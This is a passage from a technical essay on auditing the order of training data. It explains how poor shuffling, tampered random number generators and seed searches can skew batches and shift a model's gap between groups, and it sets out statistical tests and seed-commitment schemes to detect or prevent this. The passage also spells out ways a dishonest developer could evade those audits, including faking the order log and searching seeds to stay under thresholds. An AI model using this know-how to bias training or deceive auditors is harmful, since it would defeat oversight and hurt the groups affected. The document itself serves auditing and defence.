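The order also depends on settings that seem to affect only performance. Reading three shards in rotation instead of 16, or reading two examples at a time, produces a different order from the same files, so an auditor can't reconstruct the order from the seed alone.

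### Shuffle buffers

Many data sets are too large for a computer's memory, so the software shuffles them through a buffer. TensorFlow's *shuffle and repeat* describes how the software fills the buffer with records, then repeatedly picks one at random and replaces it with the next record from the stream. The shuffle is perfect only if the buffer is as large as the data set. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data sets and models, uses the same method for streamed data, with a default buffer of 1,000 records.

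Suppose a file holds a million loan records sorted by group, with 500,000 from group A followed by 500,000 from group B, and the buffer holds 10,000. The buffer starts with records 1 to 10,000. Each time a record leaves, the next one in the file enters, so record $10{,}000 + k$ enters only after $k$ records have left. The first group B record, number 500,001, therefore enters after 490,001 records have left, all of them from group A. With batches of 128, the network trains on group A alone for its first 3,828 batches.

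From then on only group B enters, and each draw is equally likely to remove any record in the buffer. After $t$ more draws, group A's share of the buffer is about

$$e^{-t/10{,}000}$$

It falls to half after about 6,900 draws and to 1% after about 46,000. The last record of group A leaves after about 98,000 draws on average, so roughly the final 400,000 records, or more than 3,000 batches, come from group B alone. In experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, a few hundred final batches were enough to change the gap between groups. This accidental order could therefore favour group B as much as a deliberate one would, and it recurs in every epoch unless something else changes the order of the file.

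A larger buffer helps only in proportion to its size. With a buffer of 100,000 records, the first 400,001 records drawn would still all come from group A.

Shuffling the order of the shards as well, as Hugging Face's software does, helps much more but still doesn't make the data order fully random. Suppose the million records sit in 100 shards of 10,000, each from a single group, and the software reads the shards one at a time in random order. By the time a shard has passed through the buffer, its records have replaced about 63% of the buffer's contents. Group A's share of the buffer at the end of each shard therefore has a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points around 50%. In fully random batches of 128, the standard deviation would be about 4 points. The safest remedy is to shuffle the records thoroughly once before writing them to the files.

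Poor shuffling sometimes shows in the loss during training. Modern Descartes' *How to shuffle in TensorFlow*, a personal essay, describes the typical pattern: the loss drops very low while the model fits one type of data, then jumps back to the level of guessing when the type changes. But if the records of men and women follow similar patterns and are about equally hard to predict, the loss curve may stay smooth even when each batch contains only one sex. Counting the members of each group in every batch is more reliable and takes almost no extra work.

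### Several processors and several workers

When training runs on several processors at once, each needs a different part of the data. PyTorch's DistributedSampler shuffles the list of record numbers in the same way on every processor and then gives each processor its own share. The developer has to call `set_epoch` at the start of every epoch. Otherwise, according to the documentation, the sampler uses the same order in every epoch. Developers can easily copy this mistake from example code. In the forum thread *Why is 'sampler.set_epoch(epoch)' needed for DistributedSampler?*, a user reports seeing some example programs that include the call and others that skip it.

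The developer then gets shuffle-once when she thinks she has random reshuffling. The order is random, but LeDoux's experiments suggest that the effects of repeating it can build up. An auditor can find the fault by comparing the record numbers in the first batches of two epochs. If the sampler reshuffles every epoch, these numbers will almost never match.

Repeating the order also matters when the records don't divide evenly among processors. Suppose 1,000,003 records go to eight processors. The sampler either repeats five records to make the shares equal or, with another setting, leaves three out. A new shuffle would affect different records in each epoch, but with a repeated order the same five count double throughout training, or the same three never appear. An auditor who counts appearances to detect batch replacement should therefore expect a few harmless repeats.

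All the processors must use the same seed. If each had its own, they would take their shares from different shuffles. With eight processors, about a third of the records would be missing from any given epoch, because each record has a $(7/8)^8 = 34\%$ chance of being in no processor's share. Other records would appear more than once.

Worker processes, which load data in the background, can cause similar problems. Each worker gets its own copy of a streamed data set, so unless the developer divides the work, every worker returns every record. In PyTorch's example, two workers reading the numbers 3 to 6 return 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6. Hugging Face's software avoids this by dividing the shards among the workers, so with 64 shards and four workers, each worker reads 16. But each worker builds its own batches, so two records assigned to different workers can't appear in the same batch during that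 epoch.

PyTorch's data loader can also return batches as soon as they are ready instead of in sequence. According to the documentation, this may skew the distribution of imbalanced data. For example, if one group's photographs have a higher resolution and take longer to load, batches with many of them will tend to arrive late.

### Restarts in the middle of an epoch

Long training jobs often stop early because a machine fails or another job needs it. To resume exactly where a job stopped, the software must track which records it has already used in the current epoch. According to TensorFlow's guide, there is "no easy, satisfactory solution" to this. With a shuffle buffer, exact resumption is probably impossible without either replaying the whole pipeline or having saved the buffer's contents. The simplest workaround is to read the shards one after another without shuffling, which the guide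 recommends only for huge data sets and a single epoch.

If the job instead goes back to the start of the epoch after crashing 60% of the way through, it trains on the first 60% of the records twice and the rest once. With a good shuffle, the repeated records are a random selection, but with the sorted file of a million loans, five-sixths of them would be from group A.

The guide also suggests saving the identifier of each example as the software reads it. The resulting file lets the developer resume training correctly, and an auditor can use it as an order log.

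Re-running the pipeline later can't always replace such a log. According to the documentation for Ray, a framework for spreading work over many machines, row order may vary between runs even with a fixed seed. With software like this, a different order on the second run isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the first.

### Where an attacker could enter

Shumailov and colleagues say the code for an ordering attack could sit in the operating system, the disk, the sampling software, the distributed storage manager or the component that fetches data ahead of time. For a large model, they add, different parties may control these components. Someone who controls the seed or the job scheduler can also influence the order, but much less.

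| Component | Who might interfere | What they could do | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk or operating system | A cloud provider or an intruder on the machine | Return a different record from the one requested | Records reaching the network differ from the order log |
| Distributed storage manager | A storage administrator | Deliver shards in a chosen order | Group counts drift from shard to shard |
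| Sampling software | The developer or a contributor to a library | Replace the shuffle with a chosen order | The source code, or patterns in the order |
| Advance fetching | Whoever maintains the pipeline | Hold some batches back until later | Batches arrive in a different order from the one the sampler chose |
| Seed | The developer or anyone who can edit the settings | Try many seeds and keep one | Records of the discarded runs |
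| Job scheduler | Anyone who can stop and restart the job | Restart until a favourable order comes up | Records of the restarts |

A log written by the sampler lists the records that the software requested. An attacker in the operating system could return different records, and the log would show no sign of it. To catch this, the training code has to identify the records as they reach the neural network.

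### Generators and default seeds

Even a data loader that works correctly relies on a pseudorandom number generator and a seed. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed the generators and default seeds in common machine-learning software.

| Software | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors, Philox on graphics processors | Randomness from the operating system, but system time on some Windows machines |
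| TensorFlow | Philox | Randomness from the operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None: the user must supply one |
| Keras | That of the framework it runs on | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TF.Keras | TensorFlow's | A number between 1 and a billion, drawn by Python |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Randomness from the operating system |

An operating system gathers randomness from physical events such as the timing of keystrokes, so the resulting seed is very hard to guess, and much harder than one based on system time. According to the survey's text, PyTorch uses system time only on 32-bit Windows, but the summary table lists system time and the process number for Windows in general, so Windows users should check their own version. Keras users should also check theirs, because a text seed must be converted into a number for the generator, and how the software does this determines whether the sequence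 is the same on every computer.

A framework with a good default seed can still have a predictable data order. PyTorch's DistributedSampler shuffles with its own seed, which is 0 unless the developer changes it. With that default, anyone who has the same software and knows the number of records can compute the order of every epoch. The same was true of an older version of PyTorch's source code, which seeded this shuffle with the epoch number alone.

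As far as Prabhu and colleagues know, none of the frameworks runs a full set of statistical tests on its generator. Most of their tests check simpler properties, such as whether the same seed gives the same output twice.

### How many orders a seed can reach

There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ records. A 32-bit seed can produce at most 4.3 billion orders, which is enough for 12 records (479 million orders) but not for 13 (6.2 billion). At least 31% of the orders of 13 records can therefore never occur. A 64-bit seed is too small for 21 or more records.

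The Mersenne Twister's internal state has 19,937 bits, so it can shuffle a dataset into at most $2^{19{,}937}$ different orders, even with the largest seed it can use. A dataset of 2,080 records has about $2^{19{,}933}$ possible orders, just under that limit, but one of 2,081 records has about $2^{19{,}944}$. For the 195,665 people in ACSIncome, the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

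The generator's limit of 4.3 billion orders hardly matters for statistics. Suppose that 1% of all possible orders give the final batches some unwanted mix of groups. If the generator produces its orders without regard to groups, they are like a very large random sample of all possible orders, so the share with the unwanted mix will be about 1%, with a standard error of about 0.00015 percentage points. Only events much rarer than one in a billion are likely to be missing, and nobody would meet those in practice. A small seed also slightly limits a dishonest developer, who has fewer orders to search through.

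Predictability is a more serious problem. An outsider who knows the seed can compute the whole order before training begins, and a small seed is easy to find by trying every value. Prabhu and colleagues found that PyTorch shuffles 1,000 numbers in 0.010 milliseconds. At that speed, one processor could generate the shuffles for all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds in about 12 hours.

Seeds based on the clock are weaker still. Prabhu and colleagues describe TensorFlow Federated, which combines updates from many participants who keep their data on their own machines. It adds random noise to the combined update to protect privacy, and takes the seed for the noise from the server's clock. A participant who can work out when the server started to within ten seconds has only ten million possible seeds to try, one for each microsecond, which is equivalent to a 23-bit seed. With the right seed, the participant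 can subtract the noise.

The same search would work for a shuffle seeded from the clock, provided the outsider has something to check the guesses against. The positions of two records in a set of 50,000 would be enough. A wrong seed has about a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of putting both in the right place, so among ten million candidate seeds, almost certainly only the correct one would match.

An outsider could use this knowledge to influence the training order, because a shuffle moves records according to their position in the file, regardless of their content. Someone who contributes records to a public data set, and can choose where they go in the file, could arrange for them to share a batch or to come last, without touching the training pipeline. This would give the contributor some of the control over order that attackers use to damage a model. But the contributor would need to know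 the exact number of records in the final training set, because adding or removing even one changes the shuffle.

### A tampered generator

Prabhu and colleagues classify attacks on randomness by whether they target the source of the seed, a library that the framework depends on, or the framework itself. An attacker can exploit an existing weakness in any of these, such as a seed taken from the clock, or add malicious code to the software before the developer installs it. An attacker who controls the seed can harm a model's performance, privacy and fairness. One who controls a library or the framework can also plant backdoors and falsify measures of robustness. Attacks on the framework are the most powerful because they can change much more than the random numbers, but this also makes them easier to notice.

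Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, demonstrated an attack on a library. Their target was randomised smoothing, a method for certifying how much an input can change before a classifier's answer might change too. The software adds Gaussian noise to a photograph thousands of times and classifies every noisy copy. If $p_A$ is the probability of the most common answer, $p_B$ that of the runner-up and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the certified radius is

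$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The formula relies on the noise being Gaussian. Dahiya and colleagues altered the code of PCG64, the generator in NumPy that supplied the noise, and tested the effect on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

One attack changed the bit that decides whether a piece of noise is positive or negative. Making all the noise positive increased the certified radius of one image to 81 times its true size. This is the paper's headline figure, but it is the maximum for the crudest version of the attack, which failed a basic test for equal numbers of zeros and ones in all 1,000 trials. A milder version, which flipped only some of the signs, reached a factor of 18 at most and inflated the radius by at least half for about 9% of images. Another attack, which moved some of the noise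 closer to zero, reached a factor of 6.

The two milder versions were much harder to detect. The standard tests from NIST, the American standards institute, reliably detected them only in sequences of more than about 100,000 bits, although NIST accepts sequences of 100 bits for the relevant tests. The full set of tests takes hours to run, so a developer can't repeat it continually during training.

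The attack shows that a small change deep inside a common library can falsify a safety measure while the developer's own code stays the same. It did not involve data order, however, and a good shuffle needs different properties from good Gaussian noise. Dahiya and colleagues also point to a precedent in cryptography. The American National Security Agency got a random number generator with a backdoor into an official standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products.

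### Differential privacy

Some guarantees of differentially private training assume a sampling method that the developer may not have used. The standard method, DP-SGD, adds noise to the gradients and uses Poisson sampling, in which every record enters every batch independently with a fixed probability. With 1,000 records and 100 batches of ten on average, a given record has a 37% chance of appearing in no batch, and it may appear in several. In a shuffled epoch, it appears exactly once. Someone who knows that the record is in the training set then knows that one of the batches contained it, which removes some of the uncertainty that the proof relies on. A developer who shuffles the data but quotes the privacy figure for Poisson sampling is claiming a guarantee that the proof doesn't cover, and the real protection may be weaker.

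### What RNGGuard can and cannot catch

Prabhu and colleagues also built a tool, RNGGuard, to protect existing programs from weak or altered generators. It first analyses a framework's source code to find every function that depends on random numbers. The developer then loads RNGGuard at the start of her program, before the framework, and it replaces those functions in memory, so she doesn't have to change the framework.

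RNGGuard has two modes. In static mode, it enforces rules. For instance, if a call to a random function doesn't specify a generator, RNGGuard supplies one seeded by the operating system. In dynamic mode, it also tests the random numbers while the program runs, comparing samples of 100 with the distribution they should have.

Prabhu and colleagues measured how much time RNGGuard adds by training a small image network on CIFAR-10 for one epoch. Ordinary training took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. For differentially private training, static mode added only 16.5% to the time, but testing all the numbers raised it from 55 seconds to 571. Running the tests alongside the training instead of pausing for them cut this to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence cut it to 108.

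In a trial attack, the researchers changed a function that should draw the network's initial weights from a normal distribution so that it drew from a uniform one. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the function. But the tests issue a warning whenever a result would occur less than 1% of the time by chance, so even a perfect generator triggers about one false warning per hundred tests. In a long run, a developer could easily miss a real warning among the false ones.

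A more basic limitation for data order is that the tests compare how often values occur and ignore their sequence. A permutation contains every record number exactly once, whether the order is random or sorted by sex, so a test on the complete permutation can't tell the two apart. Testing only the first 100 numbers might reveal a sorted order if they were all small, but not if the attacker had sorted the records by group and each group's records were scattered through the file.

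The rule about missing generators also would not replace the predictable seed in the older DistributedSampler code, which creates its own generator and passes it to the shuffle. Replacing that seed separately on each processor would be worse, because the processors would no longer agree on how to divide the data. A secret new seed also makes it impossible to repeat the shuffle unless someone records the seed.

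RNGGuard also works inside the training program, so it can't detect a disk that returns the wrong records or a loader that rearranges batches after a correct shuffle. Malicious code that runs later in the same program could replace the protected functions again, using the same feature of Python that RNGGuard uses. RNGGuard also doesn't prevent seed selection, which works just as well when the seeds are of high quality.

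## Testing a recorded order for signs of arrangement

RNGGuard can't tell a random permutation from a sorted one, because it tests only the numbers. An auditor who knows which person each number stands for can also check where groups of people fall in the order. Every order is equally likely under a fair shuffle, but only a tiny share of orders put, say, twice the usual number of women in the last hundred batches. If a developer's order is one of these, arrangement is a much better explanation than luck.

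### What the log must contain

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to "show the provenance of randomness used to select batches and datapoints". In practice that means keeping an order log with roughly these contents:

| Entry | What the auditor needs it for |
|---|---|
| Identifier of every record in every batch, in sequence | All the tests below |
| Hash of each record, a short fingerprint computed from its contents | Confirming that the logged record matches the one in the data set |
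| Epoch, update number and processor | Putting the batches in sequence and merging the shares of several processors |
| Seeds, code version and data-loading settings | Regenerating the order |
| Group and label of each record | Counting who appeared when |
| Restarts and skipped batches | Explaining repeats and gaps |

The hash can't replace the identifier. Two people who gave identical survey answers have the same hash, so counting by hash alone would wrongly treat them as a repeat.

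Storing the order takes little space. At four bytes per identifier, the order of 50,000 records takes 200 kilobytes per epoch, or 60 megabytes for 300 epochs. Each record's group and label need to be stored only once.

With text, the developer must also decide what counts as one record. Language models train on fixed-length sequences, which the software cuts from documents joined end to end. *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of repeated training runs of small language models, used software that shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences, so the paper uses the term "batch composition" instead of "data order". A log for such a model should list the documents in each sequence.

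### Training orders that anyone can inspect

A few developers have published everything an auditor would need to reconstruct the order. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public data in the same order. They published 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for each model, and a script that reproduces the data loader exactly, so anyone can see what the batch at each step contained. A batch holds 1,024 sequences and training took about 143,000 steps, so the order covers some 146 million sequences. The OLMo language models also come with their complete training order, according to *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024).

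These releases let outsiders test claims about order. Biderman and colleagues found that a sequence's position in training does not affect the chance that the model memorises it. They also repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from earlier checkpoints, with mostly feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones, which reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. That experiment changed the data, but an auditor could use the same set-up to change only the order.

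Even a fully published order must be read carefully. The standard Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a collection of 334 billion, so about a tenth of the text may never have appeared. The other version trained for about one and a half epochs on the 207 billion tokens left after near-duplicates were removed. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that the documents in its second pass are the same but the sequences may not be. A published order can also simply be wrong. The same paper left the 2.8-billion-parameter model out of its results because of a potential mismatch between the published checkpoints and the order used in training, though nobody alleged bad faith.

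### What the EU AI Act asks for

No law required Biderman and colleagues to publish any of this, but a lender in the European Union might have to keep such a log. The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must draw up technical documentation that contains at least the information listed in *Annex IV*.

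The documentation required by Annex IV must describe the steps of development, the "training methodologies and techniques", and the training data, including its origin, selection, labelling and cleaning. It must also give the system's accuracy for particular groups and the measures used to test for potentially discriminatory effects, with signed and dated test reports. The annex does not mention data order, shuffling, batches or seeds. A regulator could argue that a description of training methods should cover the sampler, but a sentence saying that the developer shuffled the data would probably satisfy the wording. The required "test logs" cover only testing, so they don't show what the model trained on.

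The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 24 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in the same list. The amendment left Annex IV unchanged. Small and medium-sized firms could already supply the information in a simplified form, and the amendment lets somewhat larger firms (small mid-caps) do the same. A credit model on the market before the new date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

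The amendment also affects the log's group column. It lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. No other party may access the data, and the provider must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside auditor may therefore never see each applicant's ethnicity. The developer could save each group's count per batch before deleting the attribute, but the auditor would then have to trust those counts or watch the developer compute them. Sex and age are not in this sensitive category, so they pose less difficulty.

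### Counting every record

The simplest test is to count how many times each record appears in an epoch. Random reshuffling uses each record exactly once, so even one repeat needs an explanation, and the auditor needs no statistics. This test detects batch replacement but not batch reordering or batch reshuffling, which use every record exactly once.

Harmless causes also leave patterns in the order. For example, a training set of 50,000 records fills 390 batches of 128 and leaves 80 records over, and many developers drop that incomplete batch. If the data is reshuffled every epoch, a record misses about one epoch in 625 on average. Over 300 epochs, most records would miss none, and hardly any would miss more than six. But if the same 80 records are dropped every time, the model never learns from them, although each epoch looks normal on its own. The auditor should therefore also count each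 record's appearances over the whole run.

### Counting groups in each batch

Next the auditor asks whether the groups are spread over the batches as a shuffle would spread them. If the set has $N$ records, $K$ of them from the minority, a random batch of $n$ contains exactly $k$ minority records with probability

$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without putting anything back. With $p=K/N$, its mean is $np$ and its variance is

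$$np(1-p)\,\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 records come from the minority. A random batch of 128 then contains 12.8 minority records on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so a batch with 18 is not unusual.

To judge all the batches together, the auditor can use a chi-squared test, which Prabhu and colleagues describe as a check on a generator's output. Here she applies it to the batches, counting the incomplete one too. If batch $i$ has $n_i$ records, $x_i$ of them from the minority, she calculates

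$$D=\sum_i \frac{(x_i-n_ip)^2}{n_ip(1-p)}$$

With 391 batches, a fair shuffle gives a chi-square statistic of about 390 for the minority counts per batch, with a standard deviation of about 28. A much higher value means that minority records cluster in certain batches, as they would after a poor shuffle of a sorted file.

A much lower value is also suspicious. If every full batch held 12 or 13 minority records, $D$ would be about 5, which is far too low to be chance. Some developers deliberately balance their batches like this and say so. But Ganesh and colleagues built their orders by filling the final batches in exact ratios, which would also make the counts too regular. An adversary could avoid this regularity by adding some random variation.

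### The first and final batches

A skew at the end of an epoch can go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary batches, and order affected the gap between groups most at the end. The auditor should therefore test the final batches separately, and the first ones too, in case an early skew has lasting effects. Pooling several batches makes this test far more sensitive. The next table shows what happens in the example if the minority's share doubles from 10% to 20% at the end of an epoch (treating all batches as full).

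| Final batches pooled | Expected minority records | Standard deviation | Count if the share doubles | Standard deviations out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 25.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 128 | 10.6 | 256 | 12 |
| 50 | 640 | 22.4 | 1,280 | 29 |
| 100 | 1,280 | 29.3 | 2,560 | 44 |

A fair shuffle has practically no chance of producing a count 44 standard deviations from the mean. The test can also detect smaller skews. In a single test with a 1% false-alarm rate, a total below about 1,205 or above about 1,355 in the last 100 batches would be suspicious, and 1,355 is a share of only 10.6%.

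Because the auditor doesn't know in advance where an arranged stretch begins, she can go through the epoch record by record, comparing the running total of minority records with the total expected at that point. In a fair shuffle of this data set, the largest difference stays below about 109 records 99% of the time. (This is a form of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and 109 is 1.63 times $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$.) In the arranged order, the largest difference is 1,280, at the point where the skew begins.

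The auditor has to count every combination of group and label, because counting by group alone would miss the adversarial order that Ganesh and colleagues built, which keeps the ratio of women to men constant. In the earlier invented example of 900 people, the last 800 records contain 400 women, the number expected from a shuffle. But only 100 of those women are high earners, while a shuffle would put about 133 there, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the count is 9.5 standard deviations too low.

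The balanced order, which is meant to make the model fairer, fails the same test by the same margin. Its last 600 records contain 150 high-earning women, 9.5 standard deviations above the expected 100. The test shows only that the records were arranged, so the auditor has to find out why by other means.

### Trends and clusters in loss and label

Someone who wants to damage a model may ignore groups and sort the records by loss. To check for this, the auditor needs every record's loss, computed with the same weights, preferably from a checkpoint at the start of the epoch. Losses recorded during training are unsuitable because they tend to fall as the network learns, whatever the order.

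She then averages the losses in each batch and calculates two correlations. One is between a batch's rank by loss and its position in the epoch. The other, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is between each batch and the next. For the four sequences that Shumailov and colleagues tried, with eight batches whose losses are 1 to 8, the results are:

| Sequence | Correlation with position | Correlation with the next batch |
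|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| High to low | −1.00 | 0.63 |
| Oscillating inward | −0.19 | −0.82 |
| Oscillating outward | 0.19 | −0.82 |

A search for trends alone would miss the oscillating sequences. With 391 batches, the correlation between a batch's loss and its position is practically zero in these sequences, while the correlation between its loss and the next batch's loss is close to −1. In a fair shuffle, both correlations are close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The auditor's losses will differ from those the attacker used, but they don't have to match closely, because a correlation of 0.2 is already four standard deviations from zero.

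These correlations test the sequence of batches. Batch reshuffling also changes which records share a batch, which affects how much the batches differ. In a fair shuffle with batches of 128 records, the variance of the batch averages is about 1/128 of the variance among single records. If the attacker sorts the records before dividing them into batches, the two variances are nearly equal. An auditor should also check how the labels are spread across batches by applying the chi-squared test to each class. The most damaging arrangement that Shumailov and colleagues tried, an epoch in which every batch holds a single class, would fail this test immediately.

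### Choosing thresholds for many tests

A fair shuffle will fail some tests if the auditor runs enough of them. At the usual 5% level, a batch in the example looks suspicious if it has fewer than 7 or more than 20 minority records. About 15 of the 391 batches in a fairly shuffled epoch would fall outside that range.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the epoch below 1%, the auditor would question a batch only if it had no minority records or at least 30. A developer could then put 25 or 26 minority records in each of the last 100 batches without triggering an alarm. The pooled count for those batches would still be 44 standard deviations from its expected value, so the auditor should rely more on a few pooled tests than on hundreds of separate ones.

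Correcting for the number of tests makes pooled tests only slightly less sensitive. Applying the four window sizes in the earlier table to both ends of 300 epochs makes 2,400 tests, so an overall false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 4.6 standard deviations for each test. For the last 100 batches, this threshold is a deviation of 135 records, which is small enough to detect a rise in the minority's share from 10% to about 11%. The auditor could also reserve half of the permitted false-alarm rate for the final epoch, since it matters most.

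The formulas are approximations, and they become unreliable when a group is very small or a few losses are extreme. A safer method is for the auditor to shuffle the records 10,000 times, run all the tests on each shuffle and note each shuffle's most extreme result. If the most extreme result for the developer's order is more extreme than 99% of these, the order fails at the 1% level, however many tests there were and however much they overlap. This takes little compute because it involves no training.

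The auditor should write down the groups, windows and thresholds before opening the log. Otherwise she could keep trying combinations until one looked suspicious. She should also decide beforehand how to respond if the order fails the test. A result five standard deviations from what random shuffling would produce on average may come from a badly set shuffle buffer, so it is more sensible to ask for the code before making an accusation.

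### Orders that pass every test

Some harmful orders would pass all these tests, most obviously those arranged by an attribute that nobody recorded. If the log has a column for sex but none for disability, the developer can put every disabled applicant at the start of the epoch, and the counts by sex will look normal.

An adversary can also keep all the counts right and choose which members of a group come last. Suppose the final batches contain the expected number of minority applicants who repaid, but all of these applicants have unusually high incomes. The model may then learn to approve only high-income members of the minority. The auditor can check for this by training a small classifier to tell early records from late ones, using every column, and testing it on records it has not seen. If the order is random, the classifier can beat chance only by luck. But this method, too, can only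 find patterns in the recorded columns, and a weak classifier may miss a subtle one.

Seed selection is harder to detect because the chosen order came from a fair shuffle. Keeping the most skewed of 50 shuffles would add about 66 minority records to the last 100 batches, well within the normal range. A developer can also search a million seeds without training anything and pick one that stays just below the auditor's threshold. The tests do limit the skew, since at 4.6 standard deviations the minority's share of those batches rises only to about 11%. But they limit only the counts, and the gap between groups can change without any change in the counts. For example, Ganesh and colleagues pushed models towards high average odds using final batches from an ordinary random order.

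If replaying the loader with the recorded seed and code reproduces the logged order exactly, the auditor knows that nobody rearranged the records after the shuffle. But she still doesn't know how many other seeds the developer tried.

Finally, the log may be false. A developer who trained on an arranged order can shuffle the identifiers afterwards and hand over the result as the log. That file would do as well as an accurate log in every one of these tests, because its order is random, even though the model was trained on a different one.

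## Fixing the order before training so that it cannot be chosen

No test of a finished order can show how many other orders the developer tried. The developer and the auditor can address this by agreeing, before training starts, on a rule that picks the order.

Using the same seed every time does not stop a dishonest developer from choosing the order. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of teams of learning agents, uses one process seed, 42, to control the initial weights and the batch order for every method, and presents its comparisons as conditional on that single draw. This is honest research practice, but a developer who knows that the seed will be 42 can shuffle a list of position numbers, see which ones end up last, and put the records of her choice in those positions in the file. She can get any order she likes this way, even one sorted by sex. The seed must therefore depend on something that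 nobody knows until the data are final.

### A seed computed from the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud compute the seed from the data. Their scheme, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, relies on a cryptographic hash function $H$. Changing one bit of a file produces an unrelated hash, and the only known way to get a particular hash is to keep guessing. The developer hashes each of her $a$ records, joins the hashes end to end (written $\circ$), adds a 32-bit number of her own and hashes the result:

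$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\cdots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

One public generator turns $s$ into the data order, and another turns it into the network's initial weights. The developer can also set aside the last records in the order as validation data, so that she does not choose the validation set either. An auditor who has the record hashes and the added number can recompute $s$, the data order, the initial weights and the validation set.

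The scheme protects against lies about the training data but not against unfair orders. Suppose a developer trained her model on forbidden text and wants to claim that she used a permitted data set instead. Without the scheme, she could claim that the initial weights were already close to the final ones, or invent records whose gradients move the weights towards their final values. Under the scheme, any change to the data changes both the order and the initial weights, so she can't know what the weights will be when the model trains on an invented record.

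Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud state several limits of their scheme. Their argument treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. Someone might construct records that push a network in a chosen direction whatever its weights, though no such method is known. The scheme does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during training. If the data arrive in instalments, the developer computes a new seed for each one, but every instalment must be large enough that she can't get a particular order by trial and error.

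That condition is too weak to ensure fairness. A biased lender can use any order with too few minority records near the end, so it doesn't help that nobody will ever produce one particular order of 50,000 records by chance. If one order in a million is skewed enough, the lender will find one in about a million attempts, however large the data set.

Each attempt takes very little computation. The added number is there "to allow the Prover to run multiple experiments with different seeds", so the developer can use it to try 4.3 billion orders without changing any record. If the auditor requires that number to be zero, the developer can still change the seed by rearranging the file, because the formula depends on the sequence of the hashes. If the auditor also requires the hashes to be sorted, the developer can edit a harmless detail, such as writing "St" instead of "Street" in an address. Twenty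 records with one optional edit each give $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, versions of the data set, each with its own seed.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar variant as a protection against attacks on the order. The developer sorts the hashes and uses a combined hash of the whole data set to determine the order. She can then no longer change the order by rearranging the file, but she can still change it by editing records, and keep the version she likes best.

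### How far a seed search can skew the order

Take the earlier example of 50,000 records, 5,000 of them from the minority. In a fair shuffle, the last 12,800 records contain 1,280 minority records on average, with a standard deviation of 29.3. The largest of a million draws from a normal distribution lies about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of a million seeds would give

$$1{,}280 + 4.86 \times 29.3 \approx 1{,}422$$

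minority records, or 11.1%. The search achieves more if the developer cares only about a shorter stretch at the end.

| Seeds tried | Minority share of the last 12,800 records | Of the last 1,280 | Of the last 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 13% | 19% |
| 1 million | 11.1% | 14% | 25% |
| 4.3 billion | 11.5% | 16% | 30% |

If one processor takes half a millisecond to shuffle 50,000 records, it can try a million seeds in about eight minutes and all 4.3 billion in 25 days.

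These gains are modest compared with what a developer can achieve by arranging the records by hand. In the invented set of 900 people, the adversarial order cut high-earning women's share of the last 800 records by a quarter, while searching a million seeds raises the minority's share of the last 12,800 by only about a ninth. The best order found would also narrowly fail the pooled test in the previous section, which flags a deviation of 135 records, so the developer would have to use a slightly weaker one. Making the minority a quarter of the last batch is a bigger skew, but it affects only one update. None of the studies described here trained models on orders found by such a search, so the effect of those orders on the gap between groups is unknown.

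A developer who chooses seeds by the trained model's measured gap would probably achieve more, and the group counts would look ordinary, but she normally needs a full training run to test each seed. There may be a shortcut, because Ganesh and colleagues found that very different models reached similar scores after one final epoch in the same data order. She could train one saved model for a single epoch in each seed's final order and use the results to predict which seed would give her the gap she wants. If a full run lasts 300 epochs, she could screen 300 seeds with the compute of one run. Nobody in these studies tried this, but the possibility suggests that a seed computed only from the data offers little protection against a determined developer.

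### Waiting for a public random value

A developer can't search through seeds that depend on a number nobody knows yet. Randomness beacons publish such numbers on a fixed schedule. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use one called drand, whose operators jointly produce a new value every three seconds. Nobody can predict or influence the value unless a certain number of the operators collude. Their protocol selects samples of private data for auditors to inspect, but much the same steps would work for a training order:

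1. The developer fixes the data, the code, every training setting, the point at which training will stop and the rule that turns a seed into an order.
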